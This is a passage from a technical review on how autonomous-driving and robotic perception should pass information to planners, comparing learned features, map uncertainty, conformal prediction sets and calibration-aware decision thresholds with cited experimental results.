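| DenseTNT, MapTRv2-Centerline | 0.766 | 0.812 | 0.763 |
| DenseTNT, StreamMapNet | 0.886 | 0.922 | 0.738 |

Features gave the lowest error in seven of the eight pairs, although their advantage over the plain map was negligible with MapTRv2-Centerline and DenseTNT. Decoding the map takes up much of the computation, and skipping it cut the total time for MapTR and HiVT from 22.4 to 9.1 milliseconds.

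### Why the gains vary so much

Much of the variation is due to what the features contain. MapTR and StreamMapNet mix in features from the previous moment, while the two versions of MapTRv2 use only the current images. Features reduced the average error by about 16% in the first group and 4% in the second. A map describes the fixed road, so even a perfect one contains no information about how things are moving. With StreamMapNet's features, DenseTNT's error fell by 17% even though it no longer received the vehicles' past paths. Some of the advantage of features therefore comes from additional information, which a good tracker might also supply in readable form.

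MapTRv2-Centerline is the exception. Features added almost nothing to it because its map already includes the line down the middle of each lane, which drivers tend to follow. The choice of what to decode can therefore matter more than whether features are passed. For DenseTNT, switching from MapTRv2 to MapTRv2-Centerline cut the error by 0.50 metres, more than features did with any map estimator.

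The rise in DenseTNT's error with uncertainty, which occurred with all four map estimators, is harder to interpret. In Gu and colleagues' earlier paper, uncertainty lowered the error with three of the four and made almost no difference with MapTR (1.091 without and 1.089 with). The plain-map results also changed between the papers, with DenseTNT's error on MapTRv2-Centerline maps falling from 0.847 in the earlier paper to 0.766 in the later one. That gap is larger than any effect of uncertainty on DenseTNT in either paper, so the direction of the effect may depend on details of training. The two papers also describe different encoders for MapTR. The gain of 0.285 metres from adding features to MapTR is too large to dismiss in the same way. HiVT's results are more consistent, since uncertainty lowered its error with all four estimators in both papers.

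DenseTNT relies heavily on the map, which probably explains why features helped it so much with MapTR. If a lane line is in the wrong place, DenseTNT looks for endpoints in the wrong place. A wider spread on each point does not show where the line should be, but the local features might.

More accurate maps did not reliably produce better forecasts either. In the earlier paper, MapTRv2 scored 55% on a standard measure of map accuracy and MapTR scored 45%, but both forecasters did slightly better with MapTR. DenseTNT also did better with estimated centre lines than with the true map. The estimator sometimes drew several lines in one lane, which gave DenseTNT more endpoints to choose from.

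These figures measure forecasts, not driving. They also count only the best of six paths and leave out the probability the forecaster gave it, which a planner would need. With MapTR and HiVT, passing features instead of the plain map improved forecasts by about 6 centimetres. The share of forecasts whose best path ended more than 2 metres from the true endpoint fell from 9.6% to 7.2%. It is unknown whether a car would brake or steer differently as a result, and in the earlier comparison of HAICU with Trajectron++, clearly better forecasts led to nearly identical plans.

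### Combining features with uncertainty

Later work suggests that features and explicit uncertainty can complement each other. *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) examines when map uncertainty helps, based on how much the car's rate of turning changed between the past 2 seconds and the next 2. In the steadiest 52% of cases, the forecaster's error was slightly lower without uncertainty (0.347 metres against 0.349). When the motion was about to change, the forecaster did better with uncertainty. This makes sense because a car that keeps doing the same thing is predictable from its past path, and the map matters most when the road bends.

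They therefore ran two forecasters, one with uncertainty and one without, and trained a small network to weight their predictions. It gave the forecaster without uncertainty an average weight of 0.82 in steady driving and 0.37 otherwise. They also replaced the separate spreads in each direction with a full covariance, which can follow the line of a curving road. With MapTR and HiVT, the error was 0.391 metres with the original uncertainty method and 0.362 with features. A weighted mixture of a feature-based forecaster and one with the new uncertainty reduced it to 0.349. Mixing two forecasters often reduces error even when neither has information the other lacks, so a fairer comparison would also mix two feature-based forecasters.

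A better uncertainty estimate can narrow the gap without passing features. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate the map twice, once from deeper image features and once from shallower ones, and use the disagreement to measure uncertainty separately for each line's position and type. With MapTRv2-Centerline and HiVT, the error was 0.343 metres, lower than any figure in the table above. With MapTR and HiVT it was 0.366, about the same as with features. With MapTR and DenseTNT it was 0.954, much higher than the 0.761 with features.

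Sun and colleagues compared their method only with the earlier uncertainty method, so these comparisons with features use results from different training runs. Their second estimate also adds parameters and uses another layer of the network, which may account for part of the gain. Passing on uncertainty about a line's type helped more than passing on uncertainty about its position. For DenseTNT with MapTR, adding position uncertainty alone did not change the average error.

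A system can also compute confidence before it builds a map. *Mapping like a Skeptic* (2025) computes a confidence score for each camera's features when it projects them onto the grid.

### End-to-end driving

An *end-to-end* driving system trains perception, prediction and planning as one network. Few of these systems pass only learned features between stages. UniAD and VAD, two influential designs from 2023, also produce maps. Gu and colleagues point out that these two systems use mapping both as an extra training task and as an internal description of the scene for later stages.

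A forecaster that receives learned features may still be unable to use them well. *BEVTraj* (Kong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) forecasts directly from a bird's-eye-view grid, with no decoded map. The paper explains that a map lists lanes and their connections explicitly, while a grid is dense and the forecaster must work out which cells matter for which vehicle. The system learns to sample a small number of locations for each vehicle and each possible destination. The paper reports results competitive with those of other forecasters that do not use prebuilt maps.

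*Vision-language-action* models, such as OpenDriveVLA, take the same idea further by adapting a model trained on images and text to produce driving actions. In a closely related design, *BEV-VLM* (2025) gives a vision-language model a picture of features that combine camera and laser data, and the model plans a path from it. The system did well with features alone, and its planning improved considerably when it also received a detailed road map as a separate input. Some of that improvement may come from facts in the map that the sensors could not provide.

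Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, provide a better test, because their map comes from the car's own cameras. They call current end-to-end systems "uncertainty-blind", since the planner has no explicit measure of how reliable the perception is. Their network estimates a mean and a spread for the score of each class in each grid cell. It then draws samples of the scores, converts them to probabilities and averages them. If $\bar p$ is the resulting probability that a car can drive on the cell, and $H$ is the entropy of that probability in bits, the cell's safety score is

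$$S = \bar p\,(1-H) + 0.5H$$

A cell with $\bar p = 0.9$ gets a score of 0.71, and one with $\bar p = 0.6$ gets 0.50. The planner generates several candidate paths, discards any that cross cells it classifies as undrivable, and weights the others by the lowest score along each path.

The next table gives results on a set of difficult and safety-critical scenes, on a scale where human drivers score 89.7.

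| What the planner used | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Features | 59.70 |
| Features and a map of drivable areas | 66.55 |
| Features, map and uncertainty | 69.19 |
| The same, with training to follow lanes | 69.74 |

The network computed the map from the same features, so by the data-processing inequality the map could not contain any information about the road that the features lacked. The map still raised the score by almost 7 points, so the planner had evidently not learned to extract that information from the features. Some of the gain could also come from training, because learning to produce a map changes the features.

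Adding uncertainty raised the score by less than 3 more points, and the gain depended on the form of the uncertainty. When Ryu and colleagues used lines with uncertain positions instead of a drivable-area map, the score was 59.02, no better than with features alone. On the full test set, most of which is easier, their complete system scored 84.3, compared with 84.0 for a leading system that also used laser data. These tests were not closed-loop, because other road users followed the recording whatever the car did.

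### Information in hidden states that the output misses

A network's output probability can also omit information the network has already computed. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in *decision models*, which read a description of a situation and give a probability to each action on a fixed list. An agent might use one to decide whether a task on a phone is finished, given the goal, a log of past actions and the current screen.

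In one case, the goal was to turn on Wi-Fi. The log recorded a successful tap, but the tap had not registered and the screen still showed Wi-Fi as off. The model gave stopping a probability of 0.65. Across three kinds of task, the models that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested treated a failed action as successful in 53–100% of cases when the log recorded it as a success.

They then trained a *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a middle layer and converts it into a probability that the last action worked. The table compares the probe with the model's own output on cases logged as successes. It uses AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen actual success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

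| Task | Output probability | Probe on the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Phone screens | 0.51–0.61 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Household tasks in a text game | 0.72–0.96 | 1.00 |
| Online shopping | 0.53–0.65 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores in those two settings are weak evidence for using the hidden state, because a simple text classifier also scored 1.00. Failures there leave obvious traces, such as the phrase "Nothing happens". On phone screens the text classifier reached only 0.59, so the hidden state was more informative there.

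The output probability concerns what to do next, which is slightly different from whether the last action worked. But asking the models directly whether the action had worked did not close the gap on phone screens. Their answers had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on successes and on failures) of 0.60–0.62, compared with 0.71–0.73 for the probe. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also copied hidden states between matched cases to trace where the information was lost. In a 32-layer model, most of the screen's influence occurred by layer 24, and most of the log's influence occurred after that.

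Using the probe to veto doubtful decisions raised agents' task success from 77.2% to 82.4% in a phone simulator, from 42.5% to 61.2% in the household game and from 8.5% to 13.5% in online shopping. In the household game, random vetoes at a similar rate raised success to 58.2%, so most of that gain came from trying again. The researchers also deliberately made 30–40% of actions fail, and the models read text rather than camera images.

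The result supports giving engineers access to features more strongly than it supports passing raw features to a planner. The probe produces a single readable probability. Further training on matched cases also raised the AUROC of the model's output on phone screens from 0.50 to 0.84, higher than the probe's 0.74 for the same model. That improvement did not carry over to shopping.

### Inspecting and replacing components

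Gu and colleagues acknowledge that features make it harder to work out why a forecaster made a particular prediction. After the Tempe crash, investigators could list every label the software had given the woman and the path it predicted each time. They could not have done that directly from a log of several hundred numbers per grid cell. Engineers could decode a map from the features for the record, but the planner might have relied on something the map doesn't show. Decoding would also use up the time saved by passing features. Features also have far too many possible values for a confusion matrix.

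Passing features also makes the planner depend on the particular perception network it was trained with. For any invertible matrix $R$, replacing the network's features $h$ with $Rh$ and its last layer $W$ with $WR^{-1}$ leaves the scores identical, because $WR^{-1}Rh = Wh$, but can change the value of every feature. A planner that had learned to use the old features would fail, while one that received class probabilities would be unaffected. So each time engineers retrain the perception system, they may have to retrain the planner and test the whole car again.

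The probe on decision models had this weakness too. In online shopping, a probe trained on constructed cases blocked 95% of purchases when a live agent used it, and the success rate fell to 2.5%. A few hundred examples from the agent itself fixed the problem.

A planner trained on features can also learn *shortcuts*, which are patterns that predict the right action in the training data but aren't the reason it is right. For example, it might learn to brake when the car ahead shows its brake lights, and then fail to brake for a pedestrian when there is no car ahead. Passing named quantities instead protects against shortcuts less than it seems to. Attackers can also target the features.

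### When a probability carries more than its name

*Concept bottleneck models* are designed to make a network base its predictions on named quantities. A first network estimates concepts that people understand, such as whether a bird has black wings, and a second network predicts the species from those estimates alone. A person can inspect and correct the estimates. In most versions, the second network receives a score between 0 and 1 for each concept, much as a planner receives class probabilities.

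Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that these scores can carry unrelated information. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images. They then trained one network to give scores for "is 4" and "is 5", and a second to predict from those scores whether the digit was odd or even. The correct answer was always "no" for both concepts, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

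The first network had never received information about odd and even numbers, but its scores varied a little with the shape of the digit, and the second network learned to use that variation. The score for "is 4" closely followed the main way the images differed, and that difference alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this *leakage* as the information that the scores $\hat c$ provide about the outcome $y$ beyond what the yes-or-no concepts $c$ provide:

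$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

Here the concepts leave one full bit of uncertainty about whether the answer is odd or even. An accuracy of 69% means at most 0.89 bits remain once the scores are known, so the scores leaked at least 0.11 bits.

Joint training can make leakage much worse. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the outcome was "yes" if at least two of three independent conditions held, but the first network produced scores for only two of them. A predictor given the true answers for those two can reach an AUROC of at most 0.875. Training the networks together produced an AUROC of 0.999 because the two scores also encoded the third condition.

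Leakage could also occur when a detector passes class probabilities to a planner and the two are trained together. The "pedestrian" value might come to depend partly on street lighting if that helped the planner on the training roads. It would then no longer be the probability of a pedestrian, and a different planner could not safely use it. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) classifies leakage as a form of shortcut learning for similar reasons.

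Converting the scores to hard labels removes most of the leakage, but it also removes genuine uncertainty. To preserve that uncertainty, *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) applies Monte Carlo dropout to the first network, converts each run's result to a hard label and averages the labels. Accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should, on data where the concepts had nothing to do with the outcome, and rose again on data where uncertainty about the concepts mattered. Even hard labels can leak some information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal a good deal about an image.

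### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) replies in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary because a list of concepts is almost never complete. He trained models to identify bird species using only 22 concepts. A model with very little leakage was right 47.6% of the time. One with 500 additional unnamed features was right 73.3% of the time and estimated the concepts almost equally well.

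Extra features can make a model ignore its concepts, so that correcting a concept has no effect. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. It penalises the mistakes the model still makes when the true concepts replace the estimated ones and the other features stay in place. The model can reduce this penalty most simply by using the concepts directly. For each species, he compared the five inputs with the largest weights in this model and in the one with little leakage. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as two separately trained low-leakage models shared. Without the extra term, 2.0 were the same.

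*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that richer representations of concepts tend to increase leakage and can make a model harder to interpret than a standard concept bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a person can't fully reconstruct such a model's reasoning from its concepts, but argues that this is true of any model whose list of concepts is incomplete. He also accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern, though one that affects neural networks in general, and does not try to answer it.

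His gain depends on how much the concepts leave out, just as features helped forecasters least when the map already included centre lines. His training method could also suit a driving system that passes both readable outputs and features. Engineers could replace some of the detector's labels with corrected ones while training the planner, then change "signpost" to "pedestrian" in a recorded scene and check that the car brakes. Passing would show that the planner uses the label, but not that it would do so on unfamiliar roads.

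## The case for passing sets of possible answers

A prediction set comes with a stated error rate that can hold even if the network's probabilities are wrong. Learned features carry much more information than a set, and may carry the most of any output, but they have no stated error rate. Supporters of sets argue that an agent whose mistakes are dangerous needs this guarantee more than it needs a full distribution that may be inaccurate.

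### Building a conformal prediction set

The usual way to build such sets is *conformal prediction*. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes its most common version, which needs a trained classifier and some labelled calibration images not used in training. Suppose there are 99 calibration images, and the set is allowed to miss the right answer 10% of the time.

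1. Give each calibration image a score of one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the right answer. A high score means a bad mistake.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$. With $n$ images and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the general rule is to take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$th smallest.
3. For a new image, score every possible answer in the same way and keep those that score no higher than $\hat q$.

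In the night scene, the classifier gives signpost 0.7, pedestrian 0.2 and shadow 0.1, so their scores are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set is "signpost or pedestrian", because shadow's score is above 0.85.

The guarantee comes from counting. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its true answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the set contains the truth:

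$$\Pr(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Here $C(X)$ is the set for image $X$ and $Y$ is the true answer. The argument doesn't require the classifier to be accurate or calibrated. A poor classifier produces high scores on the calibration images, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger.

It does require the images to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 images is equally likely. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, but successive frames from one drive don't. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) addresses this by counting each drive as a single case, but engineers then need 99 drives instead of 99 images.

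The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected. With one set of 99 images, the true coverage will usually be between 83% and 95%. Low error rates also require more data. With fewer than 99 images, an error rate of 1% requires a threshold above every available score, so the set of possible answers has to include every answer.

### When a set is all the agent needs

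For one kind of agent, a set can be as good as the full distribution. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, study a *risk-averse* agent that wants the best outcome it can promise with probability $1-\alpha$, a quantity known in finance as *value at risk*. In terms of losses, the agent finds the worst loss that each action could have within the set, then picks the action for which this is smallest:

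$$a(C) = \arg\min_a \max_{y \in C} L(a,y)$$

If the set is "signpost or pedestrian", the worst loss is 100 for driving on and 1 for braking, so the car brakes. If the set is only "signpost", it drives on.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that this rule gives the best worst-case outcome for an agent that knows only the set and its coverage. They also prove that an agent with the full distribution could not guarantee a better outcome than one that applies the rule to the right set.

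*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (Simeone, 2026) gives a short proof for a single observation. For an agent that knows the distribution, the best action keeps the loss at or below some bound $v$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The states in which that action loses at most $v$ therefore form a valid prediction set, and applying the rule to this set gives a bound no higher than $v$.

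The right set therefore depends on the losses. It contains the states that a good action can handle, which may not be the most probable ones. A set designed for braking may not suit the decision to call a remote operator. Passing sets thus gives up a major advantage of probabilities, which agents with different losses can share. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether one output could serve many risk-averse agents.

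One test of the method used chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four possible actions. An agent that maximised expected utility using recalibrated probabilities took no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. Using sets of possible diagnoses with an error rate of 2% reduced that share to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%.

The utilities explain much of this result. Taking no action had a utility of 10 for a healthy patient and 0 for one with COVID-19, while further testing had utilities of 4 and 8. With only these two options and diagnoses, doing nothing has the higher expected utility until the probability of COVID-19 passes 43%. The first agent acted correctly given these utilities, under which a missed infection was a fairly small mistake.

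### Choosing the error rate from the costs

Value at risk does not depend on how bad the outcomes are in the remaining $\alpha$ of cases. Suppose the car receives a 90% set containing only "signpost". Under the rule above, it drives on, and would do so even if a collision had a loss of a million. But the set may omit the true object one time in ten. If that object is always a pedestrian, driving on has an expected loss of 10, compared with 1 for braking.

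Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, derive the rule for an agent that wants a low expected loss but knows only the set and its coverage. For each action, let $L_{\text{in}}$ be the worst loss inside the set and $L_{\text{out}}$ the worst loss outside it. The highest expected loss consistent with the coverage is

$$L_{\text{in}} + \alpha \max(0,\; L_{\text{out}} - L_{\text{in}})$$

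For the set "signpost", this gives:

| Allowed error rate | Driving on | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 1 |

The car brakes whatever a 90% set contains, so the set doesn't help it decide. The set helps only when its error rate is below 1%, the same ratio of costs that gave the threshold for acting on a probability. An error rate of 0.5% requires at least 199 calibration images.

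Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray test with the losses for severe mistakes multiplied by ten. As the allowed error rate grew, Kiyani and colleagues' method did much worse, while the new method remained stable. The agent that acted on calibrated probabilities had about the same average loss as the new method, so sets had no clear advantage on that measure when severe mistakes carried larger losses. In a toy driving test based on real road images, the new rule also did better than the worst-case rule once the error rate reached 3%, when both used the same standard conformal sets.

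### A robot that plans with sets

*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares sets with other outputs in a complete navigation system. A simulated robot crosses a 70 by 25 metre area and must stay 4 metres from people and half a metre from trees. Its map gives each cell a probability for every type of object. The conformal version converts these probabilities into a set of possible labels, and the planner keeps the largest distance from the object that any label in the set requires.

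The calibration used 50 simulated environments. The score for each environment was the largest error in any cell at any time along ten sample paths, so a single guarantee is meant to cover the whole journey. One alternative planner built its sets by adding up the map's own probabilities until they reached the target. Another used the most likely label for each cell. The table gives results from about 60 test environments.

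| Output used by the planner | All true labels in the sets | Missions completed safely | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets, 90% target | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| Conformal sets, 85% target | 86.9% | 95.1% | 69.7 m |
| Uncalibrated sets, 95% target | 58.3% | 93.3% | 69.7 m |
| Uncalibrated sets, 90% target | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Most likely label | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

Most of the alternative planners' failures involved partly hidden objects. In one case, a person stood among trees, and the most likely label was "tree". The conformal set also included "person", so the robot kept its distance. Missions succeeded more often than the sets contained the correct label for everything on the map, presumably because many errors didn't affect the robot's path.

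The second and third rows have the same path length, and their success rates differ by about one mission, so conformal prediction may not have improved the trade-off between safety and distance much. Its clearer advantage is that engineers can rely on the target they set. The uncalibrated planner achieved 77% when set to a 90% target.

### Worst-case bounds in control theory

Control theorists often use a stricter kind of set. They assume the perception error never exceeds some bound $\varepsilon$, so the true state always lies within $\varepsilon$ of the estimate. An action that is safe for every state in that region is therefore safe for the true state.

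*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to *control barrier functions*. A barrier function is positive when the system is inside its safety limits and zero at the edge, and the controller may choose only actions that keep the function from becoming negative. The paper adds a margin for measurement error and tests this version on a simulated Segway. In the simplest case, if a car's camera can misjudge the distance to the kerb by 0.2 metres, the controller treats the kerb as 0.2 metres closer than it looks.

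The proof depends on the error bound being correct, and nobody can test a network on every possible image. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) bounds the error only near the training data, then designs the controller so that the system stays there. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) similarly assumes a bound that holds within a region and requires the controller to keep the system inside it. Errors stay small while the system is inside the region, which lets the controller keep it there. But an unfamiliar object could produce a large error even if the car is inside the region.

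Conformal prediction can replace the assumed bound with one that has a known failure rate. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) computes separate bounds for different parts of the state space, because perception errors are larger in some states than in others. It then uses *reachability analysis* to find every state the system could enter if the bounds hold. In a standard test problem where a car must build speed to climb a hill, this approach gave much smaller sets of reachable states than bounds that varied only with time. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds a search for the best way to divide the state space.

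Accepting a small failure rate can make the sets much smaller. For robots working beside people, the safety standard ISO 13855 assumes a maximum speed for every part of the human body. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026), conformal sets had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than sets based on this standard. They missed the person's true position in 1.6 cases per 10,000, compared with 68 per 10,000 for sets based on a Gaussian formula.

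### Coverage holds only on average

Suppose 2% of images show a pedestrian. If the sets leave out every pedestrian but contain the correct answer for all other images, their coverage is 98%, which meets a target of 90%. Engineers can prevent this by calibrating each class separately, using only pedestrian images to set the threshold for pedestrians. But no method can guarantee coverage for each individual image without further assumptions.

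Weather and light cause the same problem. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) used *conformal risk control*, which extends the method to other kinds of loss, to limit the share of objects a detector misses to 20%. The detector missed 25% of objects in fog with a single threshold for all weather, and 28–36% at night with a threshold calibrated on clear days. Separate thresholds for each condition brought the share back within the limit. However, the car then has to identify the current condition, and the paper's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably detect fog.

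An average error rate can also hide a high error rate for a dangerous action. Suppose a car brakes in 80% of scenes and drives on in the other 20%, and braking is always safe. An overall error rate of 10% would allow half of the decisions to drive on to be wrong. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier result with sets whose coverage holds separately for each action. These sets lead to a policy that meets this stricter requirement, but the sets may be too cautious, and a better policy may exist. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) goes further by building a separate set of possible outcomes for each action.

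### When the agent's actions change the data

The planner can break exchangeability. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) studies a four-legged robot crossing a room full of chairs. A detector draws boxes around the chairs, and conformal prediction determines how much to enlarge the boxes. The robot's path affects which views it gets, so a guarantee based on one set of views may not hold for another.

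To avoid this, they scored each of 400 simulated rooms by how much the boxes had to grow to cover every visible chair from all 2,000 sampled positions. The guarantee then doesn't depend on which of those positions the robot visits. For a target of 85%, the boxes had to grow by 0.73 metres on each side, compared with 0.02 metres when the team calibrated on the average over positions.

In 30 real rooms, the robot with the larger boxes was safe in 90% of trials. With the smaller boxes, it mistook part of a chair for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. Some of this difference would arise even if the planner did not affect the views, because each trial includes many views and errors across them add up.

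The stronger guarantee also lets the robot combine views by treating a spot as occupied only if every view so far has marked it as occupied. This quickly shrinks the enlarged boxes. If each view had a separate guarantee, combining them would be risky because the chances of error could add up over the views, as they can over the steps of a plan.

Dixit and colleagues assume that the obstacles stay still, but other drivers react to the car. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes the circular problem this creates. Engineers calibrate a margin using data from the old controller. Adding that margin to the planner changes how the car behaves, other road users respond to the change, and the old data no longer represent what the car meets.

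*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) widens the margin after each policy update to allow for the error the new policy may add. If the calibrated margin is 0.5 metres and the new policy can increase the error by at most 0.2 metres, the planner uses a margin of 0.7 metres. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies a similar correction to barrier functions. Both methods need a limit on how much a policy change can affect the error, which is hard to establish for human drivers.

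Another approach gives more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these weights are hard to calculate for high-dimensional data, which would include camera images. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), some other methods guarantee coverage only as a long-run average, or use repeated updates that converge but do not guarantee coverage after each update.

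### Sets too large to act on

A set that contains every possible answer is always valid, but it is of little use to a planner. In one of Dixit and colleagues' simulations, the robot reached its goal in 94% of trials with boxes enlarged by 0.64 metres, but in only 76% with boxes enlarged by 0.93 metres. There were no collisions in either case. The 0.93-metre enlargement came from a version that used more rooms to improve the detector, which left only 100 for calibration instead of 200.

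To keep missed objects to 20% on the road at night, the detector in Taylor and colleagues' study had to produce between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. A vehicle that braked for all of them would hardly move. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which predicts the space that moving objects will occupy, also notes that coverage does not ensure that the robot has any workable response.

When Sundarsingh and colleagues' robot can't find a path that is safe for every label in its sets, it explores, moving to get a better view until the sets shrink. At the 90% target, exploration made up about 19% of its route. This works if the robot has time and a safe place to move, which a car at speed may not have. If exploration fails, the researchers suggest lowering the target until a path exists, but that weakens the guarantee in the situations where perception is worst.

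Taylor and colleagues propose that users instead choose how many false alarms, $\lambda$, they would accept to avoid one missed object. The system then keeps a detection if its calibrated probability is at least $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.01 when $\lambda$ is 99. This returns to comparing a probability with a threshold based on the trade-off between errors, which requires accurate probabilities. They plan to add another conformal step to restore the guarantee on missed objects.

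## Are the probabilities right under unfamiliar conditions and attack?

Acting when a probability exceeds a threshold works only if the probability is accurate enough. No network is perfectly calibrated, so engineers need to know how much error a decision can tolerate and whether the error stays within that limit in fog, in a new city, or when someone is trying to fool the car.

### How much error a decision can bear

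Suppose a detector gives a group of images the pedestrian probability $q$, and the true frequency in that group is $p$. The two differ by at most $e$, and all losses lie between 0 and $L$. If $L(a,1)$ is the loss from action $a$ when a pedestrian is present and $L(a,0)$ the loss when none is, the expected loss at $p$ is

$$R(a,p) = p\,L(a,1) + (1-p)\,L(a,0)$$

Replacing $q$ with $p$ changes this by $(p-q)\,(L(a,1)-L(a,0))$, which is at most $eL$ in size. Let $a_q$ be the best action at $q$, which the planner takes, and $a_p$ the best action at $p$. Then

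$$R(a_q,p) \le R(a_q,q) + eL \le R(a_p,q) + eL \le R(a_p,p) + 2eL$$

The middle step holds because $a_q$ is the best action at $q$, and the other two steps each add at most $eL$. The error therefore adds at most $2eL$ to the planner's expected loss.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) shows that the same limit holds for averages. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the average extra loss is at most twice the expected calibration error. Some decisions reach this limit. For example, if an event has probability $0.5+e$ and the predictor always outputs 0.5, an agent that breaks the tie by guessing "no" is right with probability $0.5-e$, while guessing "yes" would have been right with probability $0.5+e$.

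For the car, $L$ is 100, so an error of 0.01 in the probability could add at most 1 to the loss. The limit is 1 rather than 2 because braking has a loss of 1 whether or not a pedestrian is there, and only the loss from driving on depends on the probability. An extra loss of 1 is as bad as braking for nothing at every image.

This loss arises only when the threshold lies between the detector's probability and the true one. If the detector outputs 0.005 and the true probability is 0.03, the car drives on with an expected loss of 3, instead of the loss of 1 from braking.

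The same average error can therefore do almost no harm or a lot of harm. Gopalan and Hu describe a predictor whose outputs are spread evenly between $e$ and 1 and are all too high by $e$. For $e = 0.05$, the general limit on the extra loss is 0.1, but no decision with payoffs between 0 and 1 loses more than about 0.003, because few of the outputs are close to any one threshold. Most pedestrian probabilities, by contrast, are close to zero, because most images show an empty road, and the car's threshold is also close to zero.

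### Allowing for the error in the threshold

A planner that expects some miscalibration can move its threshold. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, work out which threshold keeps the largest possible extra loss as small as it can be. For the car's ideal threshold of 0.01, their formula gives:

| Largest possible error in the probability | Brake when the stated probability exceeds |
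|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 0.02 or more | 0 (always brake) |

In the third row, when the stated probability is 0.005, the true probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.02. Whether the planner drives on or brakes, it can lose up to 1 more than it would have with the other choice, so the two risks are equal. If the error can reach 0.02, the true probability could be 0.02 even when the stated probability is zero. A cautious planner then has to brake whatever the detector reports, which makes the detector useless to it.

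Rothblum and Yona tested the idea on 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries, using a model that predicted death within six months. The model was well calibrated overall but much less so for patients who had been short of oxygen. At some thresholds, treating all of these patients or none of them would have been better than using the model. A threshold that allowed for an average error of 0.2 removed this harm. For models trained on plenty of data, the same allowance was too cautious and removed much of their benefit. The allowance therefore has to match the error that will occur in use, which is hard to know in advance.

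### Calibration that is good enough for decisions

Every agent could trust a detector if, for each combination of class probabilities it outputs, the classes occurred with those frequencies. Checking this takes far too much data, because ten classes with probabilities rounded to tenths give 92,378 possible combinations.

The usual substitute is to check only the probability of the most probable class. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* that this is enough for only one kind of decision, where the agent either gives the most probable answer or says "I don't know", and all wrong answers are equally bad. The car's decision to brake when "pedestrian" has a probability of 0.2 is not of this kind.

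They propose *decision calibration*. The designers name a set of loss functions, and the loss an agent would calculate from the stated probabilities must equal the loss it really incurs:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_s q(s)\,L(a,s)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[L(a,S)\big]$$

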